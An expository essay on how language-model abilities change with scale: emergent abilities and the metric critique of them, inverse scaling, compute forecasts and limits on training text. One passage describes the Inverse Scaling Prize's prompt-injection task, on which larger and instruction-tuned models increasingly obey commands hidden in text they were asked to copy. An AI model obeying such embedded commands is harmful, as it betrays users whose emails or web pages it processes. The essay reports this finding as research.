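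The models tested included GPT-3 and LaMDA, a Google family with 13 sizes from 2 million to 137 billion parameters. Google later added PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Scores across the whole collection improved steadily with model size, but even the largest models scored far below the human raters.

Later in 2022, researchers collected 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater and called the set BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that a task also needed at least 103 examples, a human baseline and a simple scoring method. These rules removed some tasks for reasons unrelated to difficulty, so 23 understates the number of tasks that people still did better than any model.

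### Smooth climbs and sudden jumps

Srivastava and colleagues also wanted to know whether a score had risen gradually or all at once. Their measure, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) give it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, is

abruptness = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

where yᵢ is the score of the i-th smallest model. The sign is negative if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest score does. The formula divides the total change by the size of a typical step. Scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 give 4, and scores of 2, 3, 2, 4 and 60 give about 37.

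The measure is easy to fool. Scores of 2.0, 2.1, 2.0, 2.1 and 4.0 give 20, although a gain of two points may be noise. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the tasks by hand instead. Two of them had to agree before they labelled a task as a jump, meaning that scores stayed near chance up to some size and then rose well above it. Their lists give these totals:

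| Behaviour as models grow | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 58 | general knowledge, unit conversion, Hindi question answering |
| Jump with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | Hindu Knowledge, Figure of Speech Detection, unscrambling words |
| Jump with PaLM | 42 | Hyperbaton, Temporal Sequences, English proverbs |
| No model better than chance | 45 | sudoku, checkmate in one move, Mathematical Induction |
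| Better than chance, but unrelated to size | 27 | Persian idioms, spelling bee |
| Worse with size | 5 | movie recommendation, several tests of social bias |
| Too few examples, incomplete results or other | 8 | known unknowns |

By 2022, scores had jumped on about a third of the BIG-bench tasks, slightly more than had improved steadily. Gopher had done no better than the smaller models in its family on Hyperbaton and Temporal Sequences, among other tasks, but PaLM beat chance on both. Scores on Mathematical Induction were still flat. A flat curve in 2021 was therefore weak evidence about how the next model would perform.

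A task's type did not predict how its scores would change as models grew. Jumps were most common, as a share of tasks, in analogies, word meanings, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. They were fairly rare in arithmetic and mathematics, although the best-known early example came from arithmetic. Most categories had fewer than 20 tasks, so these shares are rough. Labelling a task as a jump or a steady climb is also partly a matter of judgement. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Periodic Elements, a BIG-bench task, as a published example of a jump, while Wei and colleagues list it as a steady climb.

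### Social bias

Larger models did worse on five tasks, four of which test social bias. One of the four is a version of BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some questions ask for information the passage doesn't give, such as which of the two people it mentions did something. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a biased model picks the person a stereotype suggests. Srivastava and colleagues found that bias in these ambiguous cases can increase with scale.

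Larger models did better on some bias tests, however. Wei and colleagues note improvement on WinoGender, which tests for gender bias about occupations, and list a differently formatted version of BBQ among the tasks where scores rose steadily. They also cite evidence that larger models could produce more toxic text, but that a prompt with examples of helpful and harmless answers reduced the problem. These findings are consistent with larger models learning their training text better, including its stereotypes, and with their behaviour depending on which part of that text the prompt resembles.

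### Emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the scores of the smaller models. They collected examples from BIG-bench and elsewhere:

| Ability | Model family | Smallest size at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
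| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU exam questions, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion |

WiC is their strongest example in favor of further scaling. The largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, beat chance on it even though PaLM reads only from left to right, as GPT-3 does. Brown and colleagues had suspected that this design was why GPT-3 scored at chance, and they proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. However, a better prompt reportedly raised GPT-3's score, so the ability may have been present, at least partly, well below 540 billion parameters.

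The scale at which an ability appears can differ between models. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA did not, though both are more than twice its size and took more compute to train. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM did better because it had better training text, with more code and more languages, and a better way of splitting numbers into tokens. It also had about 13 training tokens per parameter, against 5 for LaMDA and 2 for GPT-3, so it was much closer to the compute-optimal ratio.

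### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

A few months earlier, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had described the same contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Several of them, including Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, had co-written the 2020 scaling laws paper. They argued that a larger model's total loss is predictable but its particular abilities are not. They compared this to weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than any one day.

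As in the discrete-pieces theory, sudden jumps on individual tasks can coexist with a smooth loss curve because each task is a tiny part of what a model predicts. If three-digit sums account for one token in a million, and a larger model cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 nats to 0.1, the average loss falls by about 0.000003 nats. That is far too little to show on a scaling curve, although the model has gone from failing at the sums to doing them well.

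Two of their examples are GPT-3's three-digit addition and Gopher's MMLU scores. A third comes from Google models that write programs. The share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when model size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

Ganguli and colleagues thought that predictable loss makes a large training run a safer investment, so companies build larger models. But they also thought that unpredictable abilities make it hard to know, before people use a model, what harm it could do.

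### Jumps that come from the metric

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. As with the steps of a mathematics problem, the chances multiply, so a model that gets each token right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰ if its errors are independent. The table shows what happens as p rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.9:

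| Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens in a ten-token answer, on average | Five-token answers entirely right | Ten-token answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 32.8% | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 59.0% | 34.9% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one in each row. The share of perfect ten-token answers rises by half a percentage point in the first step and 24 points in the last, so on a plot the ability seems to appear suddenly. The probability of a perfect answer is e^(−kL), where k is the number of tokens in the answer and L is the average loss on them. If L falls as a power law of model size, e^(−kL) stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly, and the effect is stronger for longer answers.

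Small tests make these jumps look more sudden. A model that gets each token right half the time should produce about one perfect ten-token answer in a thousand. On a test of 100 questions, it will score zero about nine times out of ten, the same as a model with no ability.

Multiple-choice tests create jumps in a different way, because a model gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability and no credit otherwise. If a model's probability for the right one of two options goes from 0.45 to 0.55 on every question, its accuracy goes from 0% to 100%. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, improves only from 0.30 to 0.20.

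Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits. When they instead scored the same outputs by the number of changes needed to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with size. They also added test questions, which showed that even the smallest models scored above chance. On BIG-bench, more than 92% of the jumps Wei had labelled appeared under only two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. LaMDA's Brier score did not jump on the tasks where its multiple-choice accuracy did.

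They also created jumps where nobody had reported any. A network that classified images of handwritten characters improved gradually with size, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when it got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

The mathematics is sound, and the GPT-3 experiment supports it well, but the evidence has gaps. Four model sizes are too few to distinguish a smooth curve from one with a bend, particularly with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because those two metrics are probably also the most common ones in BIG-bench.

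The argument also explains only part of the best-known jump, GPT-3's in three-digit addition. If the answer has three digits and a model gets each one right independently, accuracies of under 1% (below 6 billion parameters), 8% (13 billion) and 80% (175 billion) correspond to under 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. That rise is much gentler, but the smaller models still got most digits wrong, while the largest got nearly all of them right.

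### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They plotted the loss on six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped, and on all six it improved even among small models that scored at chance. Those models were therefore getting better before their scores rose. But on the tasks where the model writes its answer, the loss began to fall faster at about the size where the score jumped. The jumps also appeared under several metrics that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that two of these, BLEU and ROUGE, themselves change abruptly. In their simulations, a small rise in the error per token makes either score drop sharply.

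Later researchers looked for jumps under metrics that change continuously. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes tests on MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of exam questions, using models saved at intervals during training. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the right option all began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The paper therefore proposes defining an emergent ability by the loss at which it appears rather than by model size.

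The multiple-choice format, which had hidden some of what the smaller Gopher models knew, may explain that result. A model's probability for the right letter could stay near 25% until the model learned to use the format, then rise on many questions at once. This would be a real jump in one skill, but it would not mean that the model had suddenly learned history or law.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares repeated training runs of the same model from different random starting points. On a test of adding numbers longer than those in training, the runs fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average. The clusters remained under a continuous metric, the highest loss on any one token of the answer. If large models behave this way, a smooth average over many runs could hide a sharp difference between runs that learned the task and runs that did not.

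A fixed limit in the network can also produce a jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only with a minimum number of layers, which depends on the problem's difficulty. Changing the metric would not remove this limit. It is uncertain how many ordinary tasks have such a limit, and a model can sometimes avoid it by writing out its steps.

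*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports jumps under continuous measures, in the vocabulary and word length of the text and in two statistical measures of the output. The jumps occurred together, so they are less likely to have come from the scoring. But the models were small, and a change in average word length is very different from gaining an ability such as arithmetic.

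*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who argue that supposed emergent abilities are really a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. If they are right, the jumps are still there, but a larger model might be using its prompt better rather than reasoning in a new way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly suggests that a claim of emergence should hold when the metric, the prompt or the part of the data being tested changes, and should have a mechanism behind it. Very few of the 67 BIG-bench jumps have been through all four checks.

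Even if a jump comes from the metric, the metric may be the right one. A bank needs every digit of a sum to be correct, and one wrong token can stop a program from running. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and they do not claim that emergent abilities are impossible.

Their account makes forecasting easier in principle, since a smooth curve is easier to extend. But the forecast has to be very accurate. Someone who expects 80% of tokens to be right when the true figure will be 90% will predict that 11% of ten-token answers are perfect, instead of 35%. Forecasters also have to measure progress on the task itself, because average loss over all text does not give the loss on ten-digit answers.

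### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Some researchers suspected that larger models would do worse on certain tasks, and in 2022 they offered prizes of up to $100,000 for examples. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Inverse Scaling*. Entrants developed their tasks on GPT-3, and the organisers then checked them on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to rule out effects specific to one model family. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won the smallest prize, $5,000, and none met the criteria for a larger one. Crowd workers agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time, so the tasks were easy for people.

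Google then tried the same tasks on PaLM, whose largest version took about five times as much compute to train as any model in the contest. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe this test in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The last column of this table gives their result for each winner:

| Task | What the prompt asks for | Tempting wrong answer | Scores as PaLM grows |
|---|---|---|---|
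| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence that contains a mistake | The corrected sentence | Fall, then rise |
| Memo Trap | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | "fonder" | Fall, then rise |
| Redefine | Treat π as 462 and give its first digit | 3 | Fall |
| Prompt Injection | Copy or capitalise a sentence that contains a command | Obeying the command | Fall |
| Modus Tollens | Judge a valid argument of the form "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | "Invalid" | Fall, then rise |
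| NeQA | Say what a beagle is not | A dog | Fall, then rise |
| Sig Figs | Round to a number of significant figures | Rounding to that many decimal places | Fall, then rise |
| Pattern Match Suppression | End an alternating sequence unexpectedly | The next symbol in the pattern | Fall |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the new fact that would help to answer a question | A fact already in the prompt | Fall |
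| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its expected value | Judging it by how it turned out | Fall, then rise |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a problem after many examples with the same answer as it | The answer of the last example, which differs | Rise |

McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes. In the table's first four tasks, something the model learned in training conflicts with the prompt, and larger models rely more on what they learned. The falling scores on Modus Tollens may come from imitating people, who often get this kind of argument wrong. NeQA, Sig Figs, Pattern Match Suppression and Into the Unknown each contain an easier task that resembles the real one. In the table's last two tasks, the examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.

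The conflict with the training text matters most for the scaling argument, because in this case the model is doing what its training rewarded. Nearly everyone who writes "Absence makes the heart grow" follows it with "fonder", so a better predictor of ordinary text gives that word a higher probability. When the instruction asks for a different ending, better prediction makes performance worse unless the model also learns to follow an unusual instruction instead of completing the familiar phrase. The third premise, that better modelling of text becomes usable ability, therefore depends on how far a task departs from what people usually write.

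Prompt Injection is the most worrying task in practice, since an assistant that reads emails or web pages must not obey commands hidden in them. Very small models could not copy the sentence containing the hidden command. Models trained with about 10²¹ operations could, but models trained with more did worse because they began to follow the command. Models that developers had trained further to follow instructions scored worst. The task was scored by loss instead of accuracy, so part of the decline could come from growing confidence in the wrong answer.

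Other results are less solid than they look when plotted. The right answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a model with a slight bias towards "No" gets nearly all of them wrong. Small models scored close to 100% and large ones close to 0%, which may reflect such a bias more than any change in reasoning ability.

### Why some scores recover

With PaLM, scores on six of the 11 tasks fell and then rose as models grew, scores on one rose throughout, and scores on four kept falling. Wei and colleagues suggest that the U-shape comes from the easier task inside the real one. A small model can do neither task and guesses. A medium-sized model associates beagles with dogs but fails to account for the word "not", so it confidently picks the wrong option and scores worse than chance. A large enough model also accounts for the "not". Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and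 did not test it.

The recovery was often incomplete. On several U-shaped tasks, including Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens, the largest PaLM did no better than the smallest. Its accuracy on NeQA was still close to chance. McKenzie and colleagues later received some results for GPT-4, which scored nearly 100% on Modus Tollens and did well on Into the Unknown, one of the four tasks on which PaLM had kept getting worse with scale. On Memo Trap, GPT-4 scored below chance and worse than every GPT-3 model.

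Changing the prompt helped more reliably than adding parameters. With one solved example, scores on the four remaining tasks became U-shaped or flat as models grew. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, scores rose with size on Into the Unknown, Pattern Match Suppression, Redefine and NeQA, and models of every size were almost perfect on Modus Tollens. Many of the failures therefore came from models doing the wrong task, and a single example was often enough to correct that. But most users do not supply worked examples, so the failures without them still matter.

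*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) applies inverse scaling to the computation a trained model uses to produce an answer, and presents tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer.

The contest's results weaken the case for extrapolating a task's scores, whether they are rising or falling. Scores on most of the winning tasks fell and then rose, while scores on Prompt Injection rose and then fell. The contest provides little evidence of how common such tasks are, because entrants deliberately searched for them.

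### A harder benchmark

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models had near-perfect scores on many BIG-Bench Hard tasks, less than three years after researchers chose those tasks because no model could match the average person on them. The new benchmark replaces each task with a harder one that tests a similar skill. The gains on BIG-Bench Hard, like the progress in mathematics since Gopher, cannot be credited to scale alone.

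*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) still describes the scores of the strongest reasoning models on the new benchmark as modest. The scores are low partly because the benchmark reports an adjusted harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the worst results. A model that scores 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. This suits a test of general reasoning, since a model cannot make up for one missing skill by excelling at others, but the headline score can also jump when a model improves on its worst task.

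### Predicting a task's score

Two papers from 2026 try to forecast scores on individual tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* collects results for a large and varied population of models. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimates the score that the best models reach with current post-training methods. On most tasks, this score follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, when plotted against the logarithm of compute. On most tasks, the curve also stayed the same over time. Mathematical reasoning was an exception because better methods kept raising the score that models reached with a given amount of compute.

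This helps a developer choosing a budget for a task that existing models can partly do. It also helps explain sudden jumps, since a steep sigmoid looks like a jump when the points on it are far apart. But it is much less useful for a task that no model can do yet. Every sigmoid looks the same along its flat beginning, so a developer cannot tell from the data where the rise will start. For example, it would have been impossible to fit the curve for three-digit addition before GPT-3, though easy afterward.

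In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast scores instead of choosing a formula. They used 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, with scores on 66 tasks recorded at intervals during each run. After seeing the scores from the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, an S-shaped curve that converts average loss into a score, had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. Both formula-based methods they tried had about four times their normal error on models with a different design, size and training text.

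The network also received the model's probability for each of about 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, because two models can have the same average loss and be good at different things. For comparison, the researchers trained two simpler versions, one given past scores and the average probability and the other given only past scores. The version with only past scores did better on eight of ten well-known benchmarks. Average loss therefore seems to add little to past scores when predicting how a model will do next on a task.

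The errors are small partly because the scores did not vary much. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training runs gave an error of 3.9 points, against 2.0 for the network. More importantly, Hu and colleagues forecast the later part of a run from its beginning, using models of at most 12 billion parameters. They did not try to predict what a model ten times larger than any yet trained could do, which was the question GPT-3 raised in 2020.

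## How far the curves could be extended

In 2020 the loss curves were the only tool for forecasting how a model much larger than any yet trained would perform. But Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their laws could not both hold at every scale.

### The crossing point in the 2020 equations

The compute law gives the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute, and the data law gives the lowest loss that even a very large model can reach with a given amount of text. Under the 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, the text grows so slowly that the compute law eventually gives a loss below the data law's minimum for that much text.

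By that rule, a run that never repeats its text reads about 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27 tokens, where C is the compute in PF-days. The data law says that loss falls as the number of tokens to the power −0.095. Combining the two gives a loss that falls as C^(−0.026), while the compute law falls as C^(−0.050). The second line is about twice as steep on log-log axes, so the two must cross:

| Compute (PF-days) | Tokens read | Loss by the compute law | Lowest loss the text allows |
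|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

At 100 PF-days there is more than enough text. The compute and text curves cross near the point that Kaplan and colleagues gave, 10,000 PF-days and a trillion parameters, where the loss is about 1.7 nats per token. At a million PF-days, the compute law gives a loss 0.16 nats below the limit set by the available text, so at least one of the laws must have failed by then.

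The tenfold uncertainty that "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gives for this crossing point looks reasonable. The paper lists the constant for tokens read as 2 × 10^10 in one place and 4 × 10^10 in another, and the larger value moves the crossing to about 100,000 PF-days and 1.5 nats. The loss changes much less than the compute because the exponents are so small.

Kaplan and colleagues also made the bolder conjecture that a transformer at the crossing might have extracted all the reliable information in written language. In that case, 1.7 nats per token would be roughly the entropy of text, or about 0.57 bits per character. Huang and colleagues later measured 0.527 bits per character for Llama-2-70B on web pages, so the true entropy is probably lower, although the text was different.

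The largest models in the 2020 paper had 1.5 billion parameters, nearly 700 times fewer than at the crossing. GPT-3 closed most of that gap within months. It used 3,640 PF-days, more than a third of the compute at the crossing, and its loss of about 1.73 nats was almost the same as the 1.7 there. The losses are less comparable than the compute figures because the 1.7 is for WebText2, while GPT-3 trained on a mixture that was mostly Common Crawl, and some kinds of text are harder to predict than others.

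Most of the contradiction came from the rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, which Hoffmann and colleagues corrected in 2022. If the amount of text grows as C^0.5, the loss predicted by the data law falls as C^(−0.048), almost parallel to the compute law, and the two curves cross only at far larger amounts of compute. Training then requires much more text.

### Gwern's projection to human-level prediction

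*The Scaling Hypothesis* extends the curve fitted to the GPT-3 models, L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048). A thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss from 1.73 to 1.24. Gwern did not know which abilities a drop of that size would bring.

In a footnote he went further and estimated the compute needed to predict text as well as people do. He assumed that GPT-3's loss was twice a person's, which put people at about 0.86, and solved

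2.57 × (3,640 × x)^(−0.048) = 0.86

Reaching the target would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would cost around $10 trillion at 2020 prices. Gwern cited an estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance halves every 16 months, which would bring the price down to about $1 billion by 2038. If the compute used in the largest training runs instead kept doubling every 3.4 months, one would reach the target in 2027. Gwern himself called the extrapolation irresponsible and said that results like this were a good reason to expect the doubling to stop.

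Because the exponent is only 0.048, a small change in the assumed gap between GPT-3 and people greatly changes the compute estimate. If GPT-3's loss were 1.5 times a person's instead of twice, matching a person would take about 4,700 times GPT-3's compute, not 2.2 million times. The factor of two was a guess, and once the units are consistent, GPT-3 may already have matched people on average. The target loss may also be impossible to reach. A loss of 0.86 nats per token is about 0.29 bits per character, less than half the lowest figure in Shannon's range for English. If the entropy of text is higher than that, no amount of compute will reach the target, but the formula doesn't account for this because it has no lower limit on loss.

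### Extending the benchmark scores instead

A forum post from the same year, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Lanrian, 2020), avoided the question of human loss by extrapolating from GPT-3's test scores. Plotting those scores against model size and drawing a line through them would have given too shallow a slope, because OpenAI had trained all eight GPT-3 models on the same amount of text. That was far more than was efficient for the small models, so they did unusually well for their size.

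Lanrian therefore plotted scores against the logarithm of each model's loss. The method has four steps:

1. Group the tests into 11 categories and rescale each score so that guessing is 0 and the best achievable result is 1.
2. Average the categories with equal weight, because arithmetic alone had ten tests and its sudden jump would otherwise dominate.
3. Fit a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the scores.
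4. Convert each future loss into compute with Kaplan and colleagues' law for limited data, assuming that very large models read their text only once.

Most categories improved at similar rates. The exceptions were arithmetic, letter puzzles and ANLI, a test written to fool language models. On average, GPT-3 followed the trend set by the smaller models.

Near-perfect scores on these tests appeared to require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost about $1 billion at the time. The more likely requirement was 100,000 to a million times, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lanrian lowered this estimate to roughly $1 billion to $10 billion after allowing for better software, scarcer text and cheaper hardware over the following five to ten years. A system with such scores could probably automate much customer service and routine assistant work, but probably not most of the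 economy.

The post lists several weaknesses in its method. An S-shaped curve is hard to fit before the scores pass the steep part, so the distance to the top is mostly a guess. The straight line probably predicts high scores too early, and the S-curve may predict them too late. The method assumes that models with the same loss do equally well on tasks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on little. The best achievable translation score was also a guess. The law in step 4 implies that reaching GPT-3's loss should have taken a sixth of the compute OpenAI used. Another set of constants from the same paper raises the final compute estimates two- to fivefold.

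The tests themselves may be a bigger problem. Their creators had often removed questions that existing models could answer, so the remaining questions might be harder than ordinary language use. But none of the tests requires long-term planning or new scientific ideas, so a perfect average score would be little evidence that a model was capable of either. This limits how far the projection supports the claim that scale leads to general intelligence.

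### GPT-4 and the growth of compute

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how researchers predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used thousands of times less compute. They measured the loss on the company's own code, which they had kept out of the training data, and the result fell almost exactly on the fitted curve. They also forecast how many problems GPT-4 would solve in a set of programming exercises, but they could not predict every ability. Scores on Hindsight Neglect, one of the winning tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize, had been falling as models grew, and GPT-4 reversed the decline.

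This is the best evidence that the steady fall in loss (premise 1) continued past GPT-3, because the extension was far longer than in most published tests. But outsiders could not check it because OpenAI did not publish the model's size or compute.

Epoch AI, the group that refitted the Chinchilla formula, has estimated the compute. The last column of this table gives the text each budget would call for at 20 tokens per parameter, which is not necessarily what the developers used:

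| Run | Operations | Multiple of GPT-3 | Text for one pass at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.14 × 10^23 | 1 | 1 trillion tokens |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | 64 | 8 trillion |
| Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI (2025) | about 4.6 × 10^26 | 1,500 | 39 trillion |
| Gwern's human-level projection | 6.9 × 10^29 | 2.2 million | 1,500 trillion |

By this estimate, GPT-4 used about 230,000 PF-days, 23 times the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail. From GPT-3 to Grok 3, the compute in the largest runs doubled about every five and a half months, slower than the 3.4-month doubling that Gwern considered. At this pace, a run would reach his target in about 2029.

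Gwern was right that companies could afford much larger runs than GPT-3, which many researchers in 2020 already considered too expensive. At Lanrian's price of 2.4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, GPT-4's compute would cost about $80 million and Grok 3's about $1.9 billion. Prices have changed since then, and these figures leave out salaries, failed runs and experiments. Still, companies had the money for at least the first thousandfold increase.

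Grok 3's compute also exceeded 1,000 times GPT-3's, the optimistic figure in Lanrian's projection. Its scores don't show whether the projection was right, because xAI trained the model further with reinforcement learning, and the projection was for models trained only to predict text.

### The supply of text

The supply of text was a more serious doubt, and few people in 2020 knew how much was available. Lanrian looked for possible sources. OpenAI's version of Common Crawl held a little over a trillion tokens. A wider search of the internet might give 10 to 100 times as much, mostly of lower quality. Google had scanned more than 40 million books, which at 90,000 words each come to nearly 4 trillion words. Speech on YouTube might add a trillion words, and companies also held private email and documents. Predicting the pixels of video could supply far more data, though with less information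 per byte. Lanrian concluded that developers could probably find at least ten times as much data as Common Crawl held.

At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training on D tokens takes 0.3 × D² operations. Training once on ten times Common Crawl, or 10 trillion tokens, would therefore take about 3 × 10^25 operations, only slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4. If developers could train on the same text four times without loss, it would support 16 times as much compute, or 4.8 × 10^26 operations, which is almost exactly the estimate for Grok 3.

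In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, told a machine learning conference that pretraining as people knew it would end. Computers kept improving, he said, but there was only one internet, and he compared data to fossil fuel. He expected progress to continue through systems that act and reason, artificial data, or more computation when a model answers. This was a significant change of emphasis for someone so closely associated with scaling, though he was describing a limit on the supply of text and did not claim that the loss curves had failed.

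### What a repeated token is worth

How much repetition helps is now a research question of its own. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to about four times did almost no harm compared with using new text. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), they saw meaningful gains up to about 16 passes and none after 40. Their formula replaces the number of tokens in the Chinchilla law with an effective number:

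effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes and R* is a fitted constant. The first extra pass helps nearly as much as new text. Each later pass adds less, and the total never exceeds U × (1 + R*).

In this formula extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models and found that the loss does rise after too much repetition, sooner for larger models. They count repeated tokens as full tokens and add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the law is

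L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

where P is the only new constant and the other terms come from Chinchilla. The penalty grows with extra passes and with the number of parameters per unique token. A more flexible version fitted better, and in it each extra pass does more damage than the one before.

They checked the more flexible law by training the configuration that each formula recommended for the same budget. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the results were:

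| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Their own recommendation also performed best at the two smaller budgets they tried. It is a partial return to Kaplan's advice. When text is fixed and compute is plentiful, a developer should eventually put more compute into a larger model and repeat the text less.

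Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly. For each run on repeated text, they found how much new text would have given the same loss in a single pass. Tokens in a second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new token at every budget they tried. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

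passes, where D counts all training tokens, including repeats. This gives between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and between ten and eleven at 300.

Larger models tolerate fewer passes over their training text only if the amount of text stays fixed. With a fixed amount, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed. Earlier studies seemed to contradict each other partly because they held different things fixed.

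Chai and Xiong's most important result for the scaling hypothesis is that, at least with one fixed training method, extra compute eventually cannot make up for missing text. With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted law gives the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data. Beyond that point, using more compute in any way within the range they studied raises the loss.

A better training method can move the limit. Xu and colleagues trained models on only 100 million unique tokens and tuned the weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero and so discourages memorising. This lowered the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42 nats. A 1.4-billion-parameter model with similar tuning reached 3.35 on the same text, so more parameters still helped. Lovelace and colleagues likewise found that strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

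Xu and colleagues then added a second training task, in which the model predicts the next token with some of the earlier ones hidden at random. This makes it harder to rely on memorised passages. The added task lowered the loss at every model size, by about 0.006 nats for the smallest and 0.03 for the largest, and they estimate that it helps as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Chai and Xiong found that the timing of repeats also matters, since replaying the same block of text several times in a row gave a loss up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than spreading the repeats through training.

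These methods stretch a fixed supply of text, but only by modest factors. The experiments were also much smaller than commercial runs. None of the models had much more than 2 billion parameters, and the collections held at most a few billion tokens, thousands of times less than a frontier developer can gather. A law fitted at that scale may not hold at trillions of tokens, just as Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data did not hold at larger scales.

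### Whether small falls in loss still paid

A developer with enough text and money could still doubt whether reducing the loss by another few percent was worth the cost. Kaplan and colleagues raised this question in 2020 and left it open. They compared the loss to economic growth, which looks smooth in total but does not show the particular inventions behind it.

They also argued that a tiny gain could matter. Suppose someone adds a string of random tokens to every passage. Nobody can predict those tokens, so the average loss rises by a fixed amount, and each real improvement becomes a smaller share of the total even though its size is unchanged. Only the distance from the irreducible loss counts, and a small reduction in that distance might bring a large change in quality. Later image experiments by Henighan and colleagues gave results consistent with this. The argument explains why small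 gains could be valuable but does not show that they are.

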